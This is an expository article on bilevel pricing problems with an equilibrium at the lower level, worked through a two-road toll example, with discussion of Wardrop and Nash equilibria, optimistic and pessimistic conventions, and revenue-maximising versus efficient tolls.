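# Setting prices, tolls and taxes for a large game: bilevel programming with an equilibrium at the lower level

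## One operator, many players: the two-level problem

Bilevel programming is the branch of mathematical optimisation that deals with two-step decisions. One party, the leader, moves first, and others see the move and respond in their own interest. The leader's result depends on what they do, so a leader who wants to choose well has to predict the response to each possible choice. For tolls, taxes and electricity tariffs, the leader is an operator who sets prices, such as a road company, a tax authority or a firm that manages power demand for many households. The players are the many people or firms who treat those prices as fixed and act in their own interest.

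The players also interfere with each other, since a driver's trip depends on both the toll and how many other drivers choose the same road. A toll therefore changes a game among the drivers, and the operator's revenue depends on the equilibrium they reach.

### Two roads and one toll

Every morning, ten thousand drivers go from a suburb to a city on either a tolled road or a free one. If f thousand of them take the tolled road, the trip takes 10 + f minutes, and each driver also pays a toll τ. We measure τ in minutes too. A driver who values an hour at 12 euros, for example, treats a toll of 3 euros as 15 minutes. The free road carries the other 10 − f thousand drivers and takes 20 + 2(10 − f) minutes. It takes longer when empty, and each extra thousand drivers add two minutes there but only one on the tolled road.

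Suppose the toll is 15 and 7 thousand drivers are on the tolled road. They bear a cost of 10 + 7 + 15 = 32, while the free road costs 26, so some of them switch. Each switch makes the tolled road a little quicker and the free road a little slower. The drift stops when the costs match:

10 + f + τ = 20 + 2(10 − f), which gives f = 10 − τ/3.

At a toll of 15, then, 5,000 drivers use each road and everyone bears a cost of 30. At a toll of zero, all 10,000 take the tolled road. The last of them leaves it at a toll of 30, and f stays at zero above that because the formula would give a negative number of drivers.

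The response map is the function that takes a price to the equilibrium it induces. Here it falls in a straight line until it reaches zero. The operator's revenue is R = τ × f, in thousands of minutes' worth of money, and the best toll is τ = 15, which gives R = 75.

For any number of roads and prices, the problem reads:

maximise R(τ, f) over the allowed prices τ, subject to f being an equilibrium of the players' game at prices τ.

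Now τ and f are lists, with one entry per road, or per hour if the operator sells electricity. *Single-level reformulations for network pricing under Wardrop equilibrium with separable affine costs* (Anjos and Neto, 2026) writes the toll problem for a whole road network this way. Its allowed set can include a legal cap on each toll, and its objective can be revenue or another goal, such as network efficiency. *Bilevel optimization with sustainability perspective* (Caselli, Iori and Ljubić, 2026), a survey of applications, calls this kind of problem one with a single leader and multiple followers. The survey separates followers who are independent of one another from followers who play a game among themselves. The drivers in the two-road example play such a game, which is what makes the problem difficult.

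### What counts as an equilibrium

The calculation above treated traffic as a fluid. Real traffic consists of ten thousand separate people, but one driver who switches changes f by only 0.001, and so changes the time on the tolled road by about a sixteenth of a second, which is too little for anyone to plan around. Game theorists call a game nonatomic if it has a continuum of players, none of whom affects the total alone, and atomic if it has finitely many players, each of whom does affect the total.

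In a Wardrop equilibrium, which is the equilibrium of a nonatomic game, every option in use costs the same and no unused option is cheaper. It is named after Wardrop, whose first principle for drivers, in *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research* (1952), begins "The journey times on all the routes actually used are equal". Correa and Stier-Moses (2010) point out in *Wardrop Equilibria* that Kohl and Knight had already proposed the same notion. With tolls, total cost replaces journey time. The condition also covers an empty road. At a toll of 36, everybody takes the free road at a cost of 40, and nobody switches because the first driver on the tolled road would face a total cost of 46.

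For atomic games the matching concept is the Nash equilibrium, which John Nash defined in 1950: a state in which no player gains by changing only their own choice. To see how it differs, replace the commuters with two haulage firms that run 5 thousand trips each. If the first firm sends a thousand trips along the tolled road, out of f in all, its cost is

a(10 + f + τ) + (5 − a)(40 − 2f).

Unlike a commuter, a firm takes into account the delay its trucks cause each other. Its cost is lowest where 3f + 3a − 40 + τ = 0. The second firm faces the same condition, so a = f/2 for each, and f = (80 − 2τ)/9. At a toll of 15, the firms make 5.56 thousand trips on the tolled road, where the commuters made 5. A trip now costs 30.6 on the tolled road and 28.9 on the free one, but neither firm switches a truck to the free road because the extra delay to its other trucks would offset the saving. An operator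 who modelled the two firms as commuters would underestimate traffic on the tolled road by a tenth.

The gap closes quickly as the players get smaller. Ten firms of equal size put 5.15 thousand trips on the tolled road, and a hundred firms put 5.02 thousand. Correa and Stier-Moses credit Haurie and Marcotte with the general result that the Nash equilibrium of a network game converges to the Wardrop equilibrium as the number of players grows. This convergence is why a model with a continuum of drivers is a fair approximation of a city with a finite number of them.

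One mathematical condition describes both kinds of equilibrium. Let x be the current flows, c(x) the costs at those flows, and y any other feasible flows. The variational inequality is

c(x) · (y − x) ≥ 0 for every feasible y.

In words, no feasible shift of traffic lowers the bill if each road keeps its present cost. On the two roads a shift from f to g thousand drivers on the tolled road turns this into

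(3f − 30 + τ)(g − f) ≥ 0 for every g between 0 and 10.

The first bracket is how much more the tolled road costs than the free one. At a toll of 15 and f = 6, the bracket is 3, so a shift to g = 5 makes the product −3 and the test fails. At the same toll and f = 5, the bracket is zero and the test passes. At a toll of 36 and f = 0, the bracket is 6, but g cannot go below zero, so the product is never negative and the test passes even though the two costs differ. The equation of equal costs misses this last case, which is one reason to prefer the inequality for a model with hundreds of roads, many of them empty.

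*Achieving Hierarchy-Free Approximation for Bilevel Programs With Equilibrium Constraints* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses the variational inequality as the common form for atomic and nonatomic games. For an atomic game, c(x) holds each player's marginal cost, the cost of one more unit to that player. *Efficient Estimation of Equilibria of Large Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Players* (Wan, Jacquot and colleagues, 2018) studies games in which the marginal cost is the plain cost plus the player's own use of a resource times the slope of that resource's cost. For the first haulage firm, this added term is a on the tolled road and 2(5 − a) on the free one. For a commuter it is practically zero.

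Speaking of "the equilibrium" assumes that there is only one and that players reach it. Anjos and Neto note that if every road gets strictly slower with traffic, the equilibrium flows on the roads are unique, so the response map returns one answer per price. Without that condition, the operator also needs a rule for choosing among equilibria. Players do reach equilibrium in the two-road example, because each switch narrows the gap in cost, but this need not happen in general. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, proved that no adjustment process that meets a minimal set of requirements leads to the Nash equilibria of every game. The assumption that players reach equilibrium is most plausible in cases like commuters repeating the same trip every morning, and less plausible in a market that opened last week.

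### Why the operator cannot simply optimise

In an ordinary optimisation problem, one party picks all the variables. Here the toll company chooses only the toll τ, and the drivers choose f. If the company could pick both, it would set the toll at 30, put all ten thousand drivers on its road and collect 300. But at a toll of 30, no one takes that road.

A more tempting mistake is to hold f at its last observed value. Suppose the road is free today and carries everyone. A toll of 9 makes three thousand drivers leave and brings in 63, whereas a calculation based on today's traffic would predict 90.

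The drivers as a group also do not optimise anything the operator wants, or even minimise their own total travel time. With no toll, all ten thousand take the tolled road and spend 20 minutes each, or 200 thousand minutes in total. If one thousand of them moved to the free road, the total would drop to 193 thousand. They do not move, because their own trips would lengthen to 22 minutes while everyone else's shortened to 19.

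As a partial exception, the Wardrop equilibrium does minimise a single function when the cost of each road depends only on the traffic on that road. This function, introduced by Beckmann and co-authors, is the sum of the areas under the roads' cost curves, tolls included. It makes an equilibrium much easier to compute, and Anjos and Neto build their method on it. But it is neither the operator's revenue nor the drivers' total time, so the two levels still have different objectives, and no single objective replaces both.

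Each trial price also creates a new game. If travel times did not depend on traffic, the lower level would be easy. Anjos and Neto point out that it would then need only a separate shortest-path calculation for each group of travellers with the same start and destination. But congestion makes each group's travel times depend on the routes other groups take. Raising one toll diverts some drivers onto other roads, where they slow down people who never used the tolled road. Some of those people then change route too, and so on. The operator learns the revenue at the new toll only after the whole network reaches a new equilibrium.

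### From Stackelberg to highway tolls

The idea of a leader who anticipates a follower comes from the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. His 1934 book, published in English as *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (von Stackelberg, 2011), analysed a market in which one firm moves first. Li and colleagues give a compact version. Two firms sell the same product at a price of 1 − x − y, where x and y are their outputs, and production costs nothing. The first firm commits to x. The second then earns y(1 − x − y), which is largest at its response map, y = (1 − x)/2. The first firm knows this map, so it expects to earn x(1 − x)/2, chooses x = 1/2 and makes a profit of 1/8. If both firms chose at the same moment, each would produce 1/3 and earn 1/9, so moving first raises the first firm's profit by 1/72.

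Caselli and colleagues trace this game in mathematical optimisation, and the term "bilevel", to the 1970s, citing work by Bracken and McGill from 1973. Labbé, Marcotte and Savard (1998) gave the pricing problem its standard form in *A Bilevel Model of Taxation and Its Application to Optimal Highway Pricing*. In their model, the leader maximises the revenue from a tax and the follower reacts rationally to it. Their main case is setting tolls on a transport network, which they show to be hard in general. Roch, Marcotte and Savard (2018) continue that work in *An approximation algorithm for Stackelberg network pricing* and describe the leader as a firm "oblivious to social welfare". Low tolls bring in little revenue and high tolls drive users away, so the firm looks for a level in between.

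The 1998 model has no congestion: users take the cheapest route at fixed travel costs. On the two roads, with the traffic terms removed, the trip would cost 10 + τ or 20. Every driver would accept any toll below 10 and none would accept a toll above it, so revenue would climb to 100 and then drop to zero. With congestion the drivers leave gradually, a third of a thousand for each extra minute of toll. Lotito, Lebacque and Quadrat (2004), in *A Bilevel Model of Taxation and Its Application to Optimal Pricing*, include congestion in the problem of a private road operator. They write the flow as a function of the tolls and maximise tolls times flow, which is the response-map form used above. They also note that each group of travellers needs at least one route without a toll, or some other way to opt out, because otherwise the operator's profit is unbounded. In the example, the free road meets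 this condition.

*Modeling Network Congestion under Demand Uncertainty Using Wardrop Principles* (2026) reports that only a few bilevel studies put a Wardrop equilibrium at the lower level. Caselli and colleagues, whose survey covers only sustainability, list ten studies in green transport and facility location alone that have some kind of equilibrium at that level. Most of the ten use heuristics, so they do not prove that the chosen decision is the best one. Wan and colleagues and the Caselli survey together find bilevel pricing in road management, freight, airlines, telecommunications and electricity.

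### The cost of one answer

For two roads, the response map is a formula that the operator derives once. A large game with thousands of different players usually has no such formula, so the operator has to recompute the equilibrium at each price.

Wan and colleagues consider an aggregator, a company that manages the flexible electricity demand of many consumers. It announces a tariff under which the price in each hour rises with total demand in that hour, and 2,000 owners of electric cars respond by spreading their charging over 24 hours. The owners differ in how much energy they need, when they plug in, their power limits and how much they mind waiting. The equilibrium is a table of 48,000 numbers, one for each owner and hour and many of them zero, in which no owner can do better by changing their own schedule. Computing the equilibrium for one tariff took 3 hours and 26 minutes on one processor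 core.

At that rate, comparing a hundred tariffs takes two weeks. An operator that sets 24 hourly prices, with only three possible levels for each, has 282 billion combinations to choose from. Methods that improve prices step by step avoid most of those combinations, but Li and colleagues stress that the standard ones have to solve the lower level and then differentiate through its solution before each step. The operator can try fewer prices or accept a rougher equilibrium at each one, but either shortcut may miss revenue that a full search would have found.

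## Setting up the model

In the two-road example, a toll of 15 splits ten thousand drivers evenly between a tolled road and a free one and brings in 75. That result depends on the assumptions that the operator prices only one road, every driver has to travel, all drivers value an hour equally, and traffic slows both roads. Changing these assumptions can halve the revenue or double the best price.

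### Which prices, and under what caps

A toll company rarely owns every road, so Anjos and Neto let the leader price some roads in a network and interpret a toll-free route as one that a competitor offers. They also require that if a toll is allowed, every lower toll is allowed too, so the model can include a legal cap on tolls but not a minimum toll.

A cap matters only if it is below the toll the operator would otherwise choose. In the two-road example, a cap of 20 changes nothing. With a cap of 12, the operator's best toll is 12, which puts 6 thousand drivers on the tolled road and brings in 72. The operator earns 3 less than without the cap, and every driver's cost falls from 30 to 28.

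Prices can also be negative. The general pricing model in Caselli and colleagues treats a subsidy as a negative price, and Roch and colleagues mention networks where the revenue-maximising tolls include a subsidy. A subsidy on one stretch of road can pay for itself if it draws drivers onto a route with a high toll further along.

### Why users need a way out

If the free road closes and everyone still has to travel, revenue is 10τ, which has no maximum. Lotito and colleagues exclude this case by requiring a toll-free route or another way to opt out, and *A Catalog of Formulations for the Network Pricing Problem* (Bui, Gendron and Carvalho, 2021) likewise assumes a toll-free path for each group of travellers. One captive group, with no such alternative, is enough to make revenue unbounded, even among hundreds of groups. A legal cap on tolls would keep revenue finite, but the optimal toll for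 captive users would then be the cap.

A limit on willingness to pay works as well as a free road. Keep the free road closed, but let drivers stay at home, and suppose that their trips are worth between 20 and 40 minutes to them, in an even spread. If the f thousand keenest drivers travel, the least keen of them values the trip at 40 − 2f. Travel stops growing when this value equals the cost of the trip:

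10 + f + τ = 40 − 2f, which gives f = 10 − τ/3.

This is the same response map as before, because the free road also took 40 − 2f minutes when f thousand drivers used the other road. Both alternatives therefore limit the operator in the same way.

Demand is elastic when total use responds to price and fixed when it does not. Anjos and Neto assume fixed demand, so a given number of travellers must get from each origin to each destination. This suits commuters, and the operator need not estimate how many people would give up the trip. Wan and colleagues allow elastic demand. A player in their model can have a minimum and a maximum total consumption instead of an exact one, and a utility function that rewards consumption, for example in proportion to the logarithm of one plus the total.

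If the free road reopens and drivers can still stay at home, the response map becomes f = 10 − τ/2 and the best toll is 10. Then 5 thousand drivers take the tolled road, 2.5 thousand take the free one and 2.5 thousand stay at home, and revenue is 50. An operator who assumed fixed demand would charge 15 and expect revenue of 75, but would collect 37.5.

Revenue may have no maximum even when demand is elastic, because it keeps rising if use falls by less than half every time the price doubles. This cannot happen if there is a price at which nobody buys.

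### Users who value time differently

The toll so far has been in minutes, but drivers can value their time differently. Suppose half the drivers value an hour at 12 euros and the other half at 24. A toll of 3 euros is then equivalent to 15 minutes for the first group and 7.5 for the second. With 5 thousand drivers on each road, the tolled road is 15 minutes faster, which is worth 3 euros to a driver in the first group and 6 euros to a driver in the second. At any toll between those two amounts, the second group takes the tolled road and the first group takes the free one. The best toll is 6 euros, which brings in 30 thousand euros.

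An operator who assumed that everyone had the average value of time, 18 euros an hour, would set the toll at 4.50 euros and correctly predict 5 thousand users and 22.5 thousand euros in revenue. The operator could not tell from these results that a higher toll would have raised a third more.

Treating players alike keeps the model smaller and reduces the data it needs. In Anjos and Neto's model, a road costs every traveller the same, so they can merge all groups that share a destination without changing the optimal solutions. At the other extreme, Jacquot and Wan (2018), in *Nonsmooth Aggregative Games with Coupling Constraints and Infinitely Many Classes of Players*, study a continuum of players who may each have their own costs and set of possible choices. The example suggests a compromise with a few groups, divided by whatever decides who pays.

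### Leaving congestion out

Bui and colleagues ignore congestion, which turns the whole problem into a mixed-integer linear program that general-purpose solvers accept. Ignoring congestion is reasonable for a motorway at night or a data link with spare capacity.

It is less reasonable on the two roads, where a model without the traffic terms gives an optimal toll of about 10 and predicts revenue of about 100. If the roads do slow down with traffic, a toll of 10 keeps only 6.67 thousand drivers and brings in 66.7, whereas a toll of 15 would bring in 75.

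Congestion makes the players' game harder to solve, but it also helps the operator, because it tends to leave only one equilibrium.

### When there is an equilibrium, and when there is only one

Wan and colleagues list conditions that guarantee an equilibrium in both atomic and nonatomic games:

- Each player's set of choices is convex, so that any blend of two allowed choices is allowed, and compact, which means that it is bounded and contains its own edges.
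- The cost of each resource is continuous and convex, and never falls as use grows.
- Each player's utility is continuous and concave, so that an extra unit is never worth more than the one before.

Without continuity, the game may have no equilibrium. Suppose the toll is zero, the free road always takes 30 minutes, and the tolled road takes 10 minutes with fewer than 5 thousand drivers and 40 minutes with 5 thousand or more. Below 5 thousand, drivers on the free road want to switch, and at 5 thousand or above, drivers on the tolled road want to leave, so no split is stable. An electricity tariff whose price rises along a line with kinks satisfies the conditions, but a tariff that jumps may cause the same problem.

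Uniqueness needs more. Let c(x) be the costs at flows x, as in the variational inequality. Costs are monotone if, for any two feasible flows x and y,

(c(x) − c(y)) · (x − y) ≥ 0.

For a single road, this means that more traffic never lowers the cost of using it. Costs are strictly monotone if the left side is zero only when x = y, and strongly monotone if it is at least α|x − y|² for some fixed α > 0.

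If c is strictly monotone, there is at most one equilibrium. If x and y are both equilibria, the variational inequality gives c(x) · (y − x) ≥ 0 and c(y) · (x − y) ≥ 0. Adding these gives (c(x) − c(y)) · (x − y) ≤ 0, which is possible under strict monotonicity only if x = y.

The same argument with two different price lists shows that, in a strongly monotone game, the equilibrium moves by at most the price change divided by α, so a tiny price change cannot cause a sudden jump. On the two roads, α is 3, the sum of the two slopes, and a toll increase of 3 minutes moves exactly one thousand drivers.

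The totals can be unique even when individual choices are not. At a toll of 15 exactly five thousand drivers take the tolled road, but the model does not determine which five thousand, since any two drivers could swap roads without either being worse off. Wan and colleagues call costs aggregatively strictly monotone if the left side above is zero only when the two totals agree. All equilibria then have the same totals. If, in addition, each player's utility is strictly concave and the players have no shared limit, individual choices are unique too. An electric car owner whose discomfort grows with the square of the distance from a preferred charging schedule has such a utility. Jacquot and Wan prove uniqueness under both strict and aggregatively strict monotonicity for their continuum of differing players.

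If everyone pays the same price per unit, revenue depends only on the totals, but when prices differ between users it can also depend on individual choices. Suppose there are five thousand cars and five thousand vans, the toll is 3 euros for cars and 6 for vans, and van drivers value time twice as highly. The toll is then equivalent to 15 minutes for every driver, so half of the vehicles take the tolled road, and they can be any mix of cars and vans. Revenue is 15 thousand euros if they are all cars and 30 thousand if they are all vans. With several price classes, a unique total is therefore not enough to guarantee a unique revenue.

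Under the conditions listed above, the costs of nonatomic players are always monotone. Wan and colleagues note that Wardrop equilibria in congestion games are usually unique, while Nash equilibria often are not. They see uniqueness as an advantage for an operator who wants to trace the effect of a price change. But Anjos and Neto point out that when some roads have travel times that do not depend on traffic, several equilibria may exist and may bring the operator different revenue.

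### The revenue cliff

The two roads without congestion are the simplest case of this kind. All 10 thousand drivers compare 10 + τ with 20.

| Toll | Drivers on the tolled road (thousands) | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 90 |
| 9.99 | 10 | 99.9 |
| 10 | anything from 0 to 10 | anything from 0 to 100 |
| 10.01 | 0 | 0 |

At a toll of exactly 10, the drivers are indifferent and every split is an equilibrium. Salas (2025), in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*, calls a bilevel problem with such ties ill-posed, because the operator's revenue at that toll has no definite value until we specify how the drivers break the tie.

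Two conventions are common. Let E(τ) be the set of equilibria at toll τ. The optimistic operator assumes that the players settle on the equilibrium that is best for the operator, and the pessimistic operator assumes the worst one:

optimistic: maximise over τ the largest value of τf with f in E(τ);

pessimistic: maximise over τ the smallest value of τf with f in E(τ).

In the optimistic case, the best toll is 10, which gives revenue of 100. In the pessimistic case, the operator earns 10τ at any toll τ below 10 and nothing at 10 or above. Any toll below 10 can be raised slightly and still stay below 10, so revenue can get arbitrarily close to 100, but no toll is optimal.

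This difference between the conventions is general. Salas shows that optimistic problems, including those with many followers, have a solution under mild conditions on continuity and boundedness, as long as the followers have an equilibrium at some allowed price. A pessimistic problem also requires that the set of equilibria not shrink suddenly as the price moves. Here it shrinks from the whole range at 10 to a single point on either side. Salas also proves that pessimistic problems with entirely linear data have a solution, but that result does not cover pricing problems, because the price multiplies the players' own choice in their costs.

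Even slight congestion removes the tie. If the traffic terms are a hundredth of their original size, the operator keeps all ten thousand drivers up to a toll of 9.9, collects 99 at that toll, and loses the last driver at 10.2.

### Which convention to use

For plain revenue maximisation, the optimistic convention does little harm as long as the operator does not charge the optimistic price. Roch and colleagues observe that a cautious operator can get as close as desired to the optimistic revenue by taking a small amount off every toll on the desired path. For example, a toll of 9.99 brings in 99.9 however the drivers break ties.

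The optimistic version is also easier to solve. According to *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (2025), the variational inequality can reduce it to a single level under suitable convexity conditions, while the pessimistic version effectively has three levels because it adds a search for the tied outcome that is worst for the leader. Caselli and colleagues report that the applications in their survey commonly assume an optimistic leader. They say pessimistic models appear mainly in risk-averse fields, such as interdiction, where the leader tries to obstruct an opponent.

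The discount argument fails when no price can break the tie. Suppose a city sets the toll on one road and wants to keep traffic away from a hospital. Two free roads both take 20 minutes, and one of them passes the hospital. Drivers who avoid the toll are indifferent between the free roads at every toll, so an optimistic model assumes they all take the one that doesn't pass the hospital. A city that needs a guarantee should use the pessimistic version.

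An operator can also choose something between the two extremes. *Games in Product Form for Demand Response Modelling* (2025), a work on electricity pricing, weights them by the probability that the players cooperate. The cliff example still has no best price if that probability is below one. With a 90 per cent chance of cooperation, for instance, a toll of 10 is worth 90 on average, less than the certain 99.9 at 9.99. Salas describes a neutral version, in which the leader treats all tied responses as equally likely.

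Whether the leader takes the optimistic, pessimistic or neutral approach can change the decision completely. In one of Salas's examples, the leader picks a number x between 0 and 10 and wants the followers' response y to be small. The optimistic leader picks x = 8, the pessimistic one x = 0 and the neutral one x = 10. The optimistic leader hopes for y = 0 but may get 8, while the pessimistic leader is sure of 4.

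A paper can adopt the optimistic convention without saying so, because a program that maximises over τ and f together, subject to f being an equilibrium, resolves every tie in the operator's favour. Anjos and Neto, and Bui and colleagues, state the assumption. If a paper does not, a reader may take 100 as the revenue that a toll of 10 will bring in, when it is only the best of many possible outcomes and a toll one cent higher would bring in nothing. Leaving the convention unstated can also distort comparisons between methods. A method that recomputes the equilibrium at the final price might give 40 for the same toll at which another gives 100, and the gap would look like a difference in the quality of the algorithms.

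## What a revenue-maximising price is

When each price leads to a single equilibrium, revenue is an ordinary function of the toll, and the operator chooses the toll that maximises it. That toll need not benefit drivers. In the two-road example, it is three times the toll that would shorten their journeys most.

### Where revenue stops rising

Suppose the operator raises the toll τ by a small amount d. The f drivers who stay each pay d more, which brings in f × d. Some drivers leave, and each of them takes away a payment of τ. If f′(τ) is the slope of the response map, which is negative, the operator loses −τ × f′(τ) × d. At the peak the gain equals the loss:

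f + τ f′(τ) = 0.

On the two roads, where f = 10 − τ/3, the condition becomes 10 − τ/3 − τ/3 = 0, which gives τ = 15, f = 5 and revenue of 75.

Economists usually express this through elasticity, the percentage fall in use caused by a one per cent price rise, or −τ f′/f. Dividing the condition by f shows that elasticity is one at the revenue-maximising price. On the two roads it equals τ/(30 − τ), which is 0.2 at a toll of 5, 1 at a toll of 15 and 2 at a toll of 20. An operator who knows only the elasticity at the current toll can still tell whether to raise the toll (if elasticity is below one) or lower it (if above one).

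The slope has to come from the equilibrium, though. If travel times stayed fixed, raising the toll from 15 to 18 would empty the tolled road, but in equilibrium only one thousand drivers leave it.

If each trip costs the operator k, the condition becomes f + (τ − k) f′ = 0 and the best toll on the two roads is 15 + k/2, so the operator passes on half of the cost. Such costs matter more to an electricity retailer, which buys every unit it sells, than to a road company.

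An operator with several prices has one condition for each price i:

f_i + Σ_j τ_j ∂f_j/∂τ_i = 0.

If two of the operator's roads compete, drivers who leave one may pay on the other, so a single owner charges more than two separate owners would. If the roads follow one another on the same route, a higher toll on one reduces traffic on both, so a single owner charges less.

The condition can also hold at a toll that doesn't maximise revenue. Suppose 8 thousand of the drivers value an hour at 12 euros and the other 2 thousand at 24. At a toll of 3 euros the tolled road carries 5 thousand drivers, the condition holds, and revenue is 15 thousand euros. Revenue then falls until the toll reaches 4.80 euros, when the last of the first group leaves. But the 2 thousand who remain will pay up to 9.60 euros, and at that toll revenue is 19.2 thousand euros. An operator who raised the toll cent by cent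 and stopped when revenue began to fall would miss this higher revenue, which is 28 per cent more than at 3 euros. The condition doesn't hold at 9.60 euros because revenue has a kink there, where a small rise in the toll starts to drive drivers away.

Lotito and colleagues find that profit has the same shape in road networks whose travel times increase linearly with traffic. The possible tolls divide into regions, profit is concave within each region, and many of the local maxima are far from the best one.

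### The toll that minimises travel time

A city that wanted to minimise total travel time would use a marginal-cost toll, which charges drivers for exactly the delay they impose on others. Every extra thousand drivers on the tolled road delay everyone there by one minute, so each driver who joins adds f minutes to other people's trips. On the free road, each driver adds 2(10 − f) minutes. Anjos and Neto call it a classical result that marginal-cost tolls can lead to the Wardrop equilibrium with the least total travel cost.

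It works because a driver who pays the toll faces the full increase in everyone's travel time, their own included. At equilibrium this increase is the same on every road in use, so moving traffic around cannot reduce the total. On the two roads,

10 + f + f = 20 + 2(10 − f) + 2(10 − f), which gives f = 8.33.

The marginal-cost tolls are then 8.33 on the tolled road and 3.33 on the free one. Since everyone has to travel, only the difference of 5 affects which road they choose, so a toll of 5 on the tolled road alone gives the same traffic and raises 41.7 in revenue.

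Total travel time, in thousands of minutes, is 3f² − 50f + 400. It is 200 with no toll, 191.7 at a toll of 5 and 225 at the revenue-maximising toll of 15. The private operator therefore makes the average trip longer than it would be if the road were free. Compared with no toll, a toll reduces total travel time if it is below 10 and increases it if it is above 10.

Even the toll of 5 leaves drivers worse off if they don't get the revenue back, because it raises each driver's cost from 20 to 23.3. If the city returned the revenue in equal shares, each driver would get back 4.2 and end up slightly better off than without a toll.

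Adding up minutes also treats everyone's time as equally valuable. Suppose half the drivers value an hour at 12 euros and half at 24, so that the operator's best toll is 6 euros. Total travel time is again 225 thousand minutes, but the drivers who value their time more now take the quicker road. They travel for 15 minutes and the others for 30, which costs 60 thousand euros in total, the same as without the toll, when everyone travels for 20 minutes. Having the drivers who value time more on the quicker road makes up for all the time lost, so the case against a revenue-maximising toll is weaker when drivers value time differently.

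A toll on one road was enough here only because there are two roads. Li, Saad and Yeung (2021), in *Bilevel optimization in flow networks*, note that marginal-cost pricing generally requires the leader to set tolls freely on all roads, which is rarely feasible. They cap each toll, with a cap of zero on some roads, and search for the tolls that reduce travel time most. When they could toll only some of the roads, choosing those with the largest estimated savings worked better than choosing at random. Roch and colleagues call the general situation "second-best" because the social optimum may be out of reach when the leader cannot control some roads.

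### One owner for every road

In one well-known case a seller who cares only about revenue still produces the best traffic. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar (2005), in *Competition and Efficiency in Congested Markets*, study identical users who choose among parallel routes and stay away if the price plus the delay exceeds a fixed amount V. One seller owns all the routes. If users on some route had a cost below V, the seller could raise every price a little without losing anyone. At the best prices, then, each route in use costs exactly V, and its price is V minus its delay. Revenue is the sum over routes of

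(V − delay) × flow,

which is also the total benefit of travel to society. The seller collects all of it, so every minute of avoidable delay comes out of the seller's revenue.

In the two-road example, suppose the toll company also buys the free road, and each driver will bear a cost of up to 40. Revenue is then 400 minus total travel time. The company charges 21.7 on the faster road and 16.7 on the slower one, a difference of 5, which produces the same traffic a city would have chosen. But every driver bears a cost of 40, so the drivers gain nothing from travelling.

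The original example breaks the assumption that the seller owns every road that can become congested. Each driver who leaves the tolled road slows the free one, which makes the remaining drivers more willing to pay. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar derive the price for two rival owners as the flow times the sum of the two roads' slopes. The same formula holds for one owner beside a free road and gives 5 × (1 + 2) = 15 here. Of this toll, 5 reflects the delay on the operator's own road and 10 is the operator's profit from slowing the free road. If the free road always took 20 minutes, the operator would charge only 5 and keep 5 thousand drivers, which would also minimise total travel time.

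If a rival buys the free road, each owner's best toll depends on the other's. The owner of the faster road charges 15 plus half the rival's toll, and the rival charges half the first owner's toll. Tolls of 20 and 10 satisfy both conditions.

| Who sets the tolls | Toll, faster road | Toll, slower road | Drivers on faster road (thousands) | Total travel time | Revenue | Cost per driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
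| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 10 | 200 | 0 | 20 |
| A city minimising travel time | 5 | 0 | 8.33 | 191.7 | 41.7 | 23.3 |
| One private owner, other road free | 15 | 0 | 5 | 225 | 75 | 30 |
| Two rival owners | 20 | 10 | 6.67 | 200 | 166.7 | 36.7 |
| One owner of both roads | 21.7 | 16.7 | 8.33 | 191.7 | 208.3 | 40 |

Journeys are longer when two owners compete than when one owns both roads, but they cost drivers less. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar prove that in their model, going from one owner to two almost always reduces efficiency. However, whenever the sellers settle on stable prices, the total benefit is at least five sixths of the maximum, regardless of the number of routes.

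*Efficiency and Braess' Paradox under Pricing in General Networks*, by Huang, Ozdaglar and Acemoglu, extends the single-seller result from parallel routes to any network, provided the seller can price each path. It also proves that Braess' paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey longer, cannot occur at the seller's revenue-maximising prices.

Their other main result covers users who cut back gradually as the price rises. The seller's price is then the marginal congestion cost plus a markup, which grows with the flow and with how quickly users' willingness to pay falls as they use more. The two-road example fits this too. If the free road closes and willingness to pay falls by 2 minutes with each extra thousand drivers, the best toll is again 15, which is 5 for congestion plus a markup of 10. The operator then keeps away drivers whose trips are worth more than the delay they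 would cause. In a numerical example with four paths and two users, which is too small to support any claim about real networks, Huang and colleagues find that the monopoly still achieves at least nine tenths of the greatest possible total benefit for all the demand and delay curves they plot.

### When the number of users grows

*A Stackelberg Network Game with a Large Number of Followers* (Başar and Srikant, 2002) lets the number of users grow, whereas the results above keep it fixed. An operator sells bandwidth on communication links and sets one price per unit on each link. Each user chooses a flow x and gains w log(1 + x), where w measures how much the user values the service, but pays for the flow and incurs a congestion cost on each link. The congestion cost is one divided by the link's unused capacity, which is the average delay in a simple queue. There are finitely many users, and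 at every price they reach a unique Nash equilibrium.

As the number of users n grows, capacity grows with it, at c units per user. For a single link whose users all have the same w, the best price is approximately

w/(c + 1) + (2c − 1)/(α n)^(2/3) × α^0, with α = 2c(c + 1)²/w,

where the factor α^0 equals 1 and can be dropped. The limit w/(c + 1) is the price at which each user wants exactly c units, so in a very large network the operator sells almost all the capacity. With w = 1 and c = 1, Başar and Srikant's exact solution gives these values:

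| Users | Price | Use per user | Revenue per unit of capacity | Congestion cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.527 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.502 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.005 |

Revenue per unit of capacity rises and congestion falls for any value of c. Lower congestion makes users willing to pay more, but the operator must also sell more to each of them, which requires a lower price. The price falls towards its limit if c is above one half and rises towards it if c is below one half. Başar and Srikant conclude that the operator gains by adding capacity in step with the number of users, as long as a unit costs less than the revenue it eventually brings. Their earlier paper, *Revenue-maximizing pricing and capacity expansion in a many-users regime* (2002), reaches the same conclusion for a single link.

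The result depends on the queue, because doubling a link's users and capacity doubles its unused capacity at the same load, which halves the delay. The roads in the two-road example have no such advantage of scale. If the number of drivers and the capacity of both roads double, the best toll is still 15 and every trip takes as long as before.

It also depends on the operator selling all the capacity. If the number of drivers doubles to 20 thousand and neither road changes, the best toll rises to 25 and revenue to 208. Doubling the capacity of the tolled road would raise revenue further, to 250, but doubling the capacity of the free road instead would cut it to 112.5. A private operator therefore has good reason to widen its own road and to oppose widening the free one.

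### What a cap on tolls does

A regulator who can't set the toll can cap it instead. On the two roads with one private owner, a cap of 5 minimises travel time, and a cap of 10 returns travel time to its level without a toll. The cap of 10 reduces the operator's revenue of 75 by 8.3.

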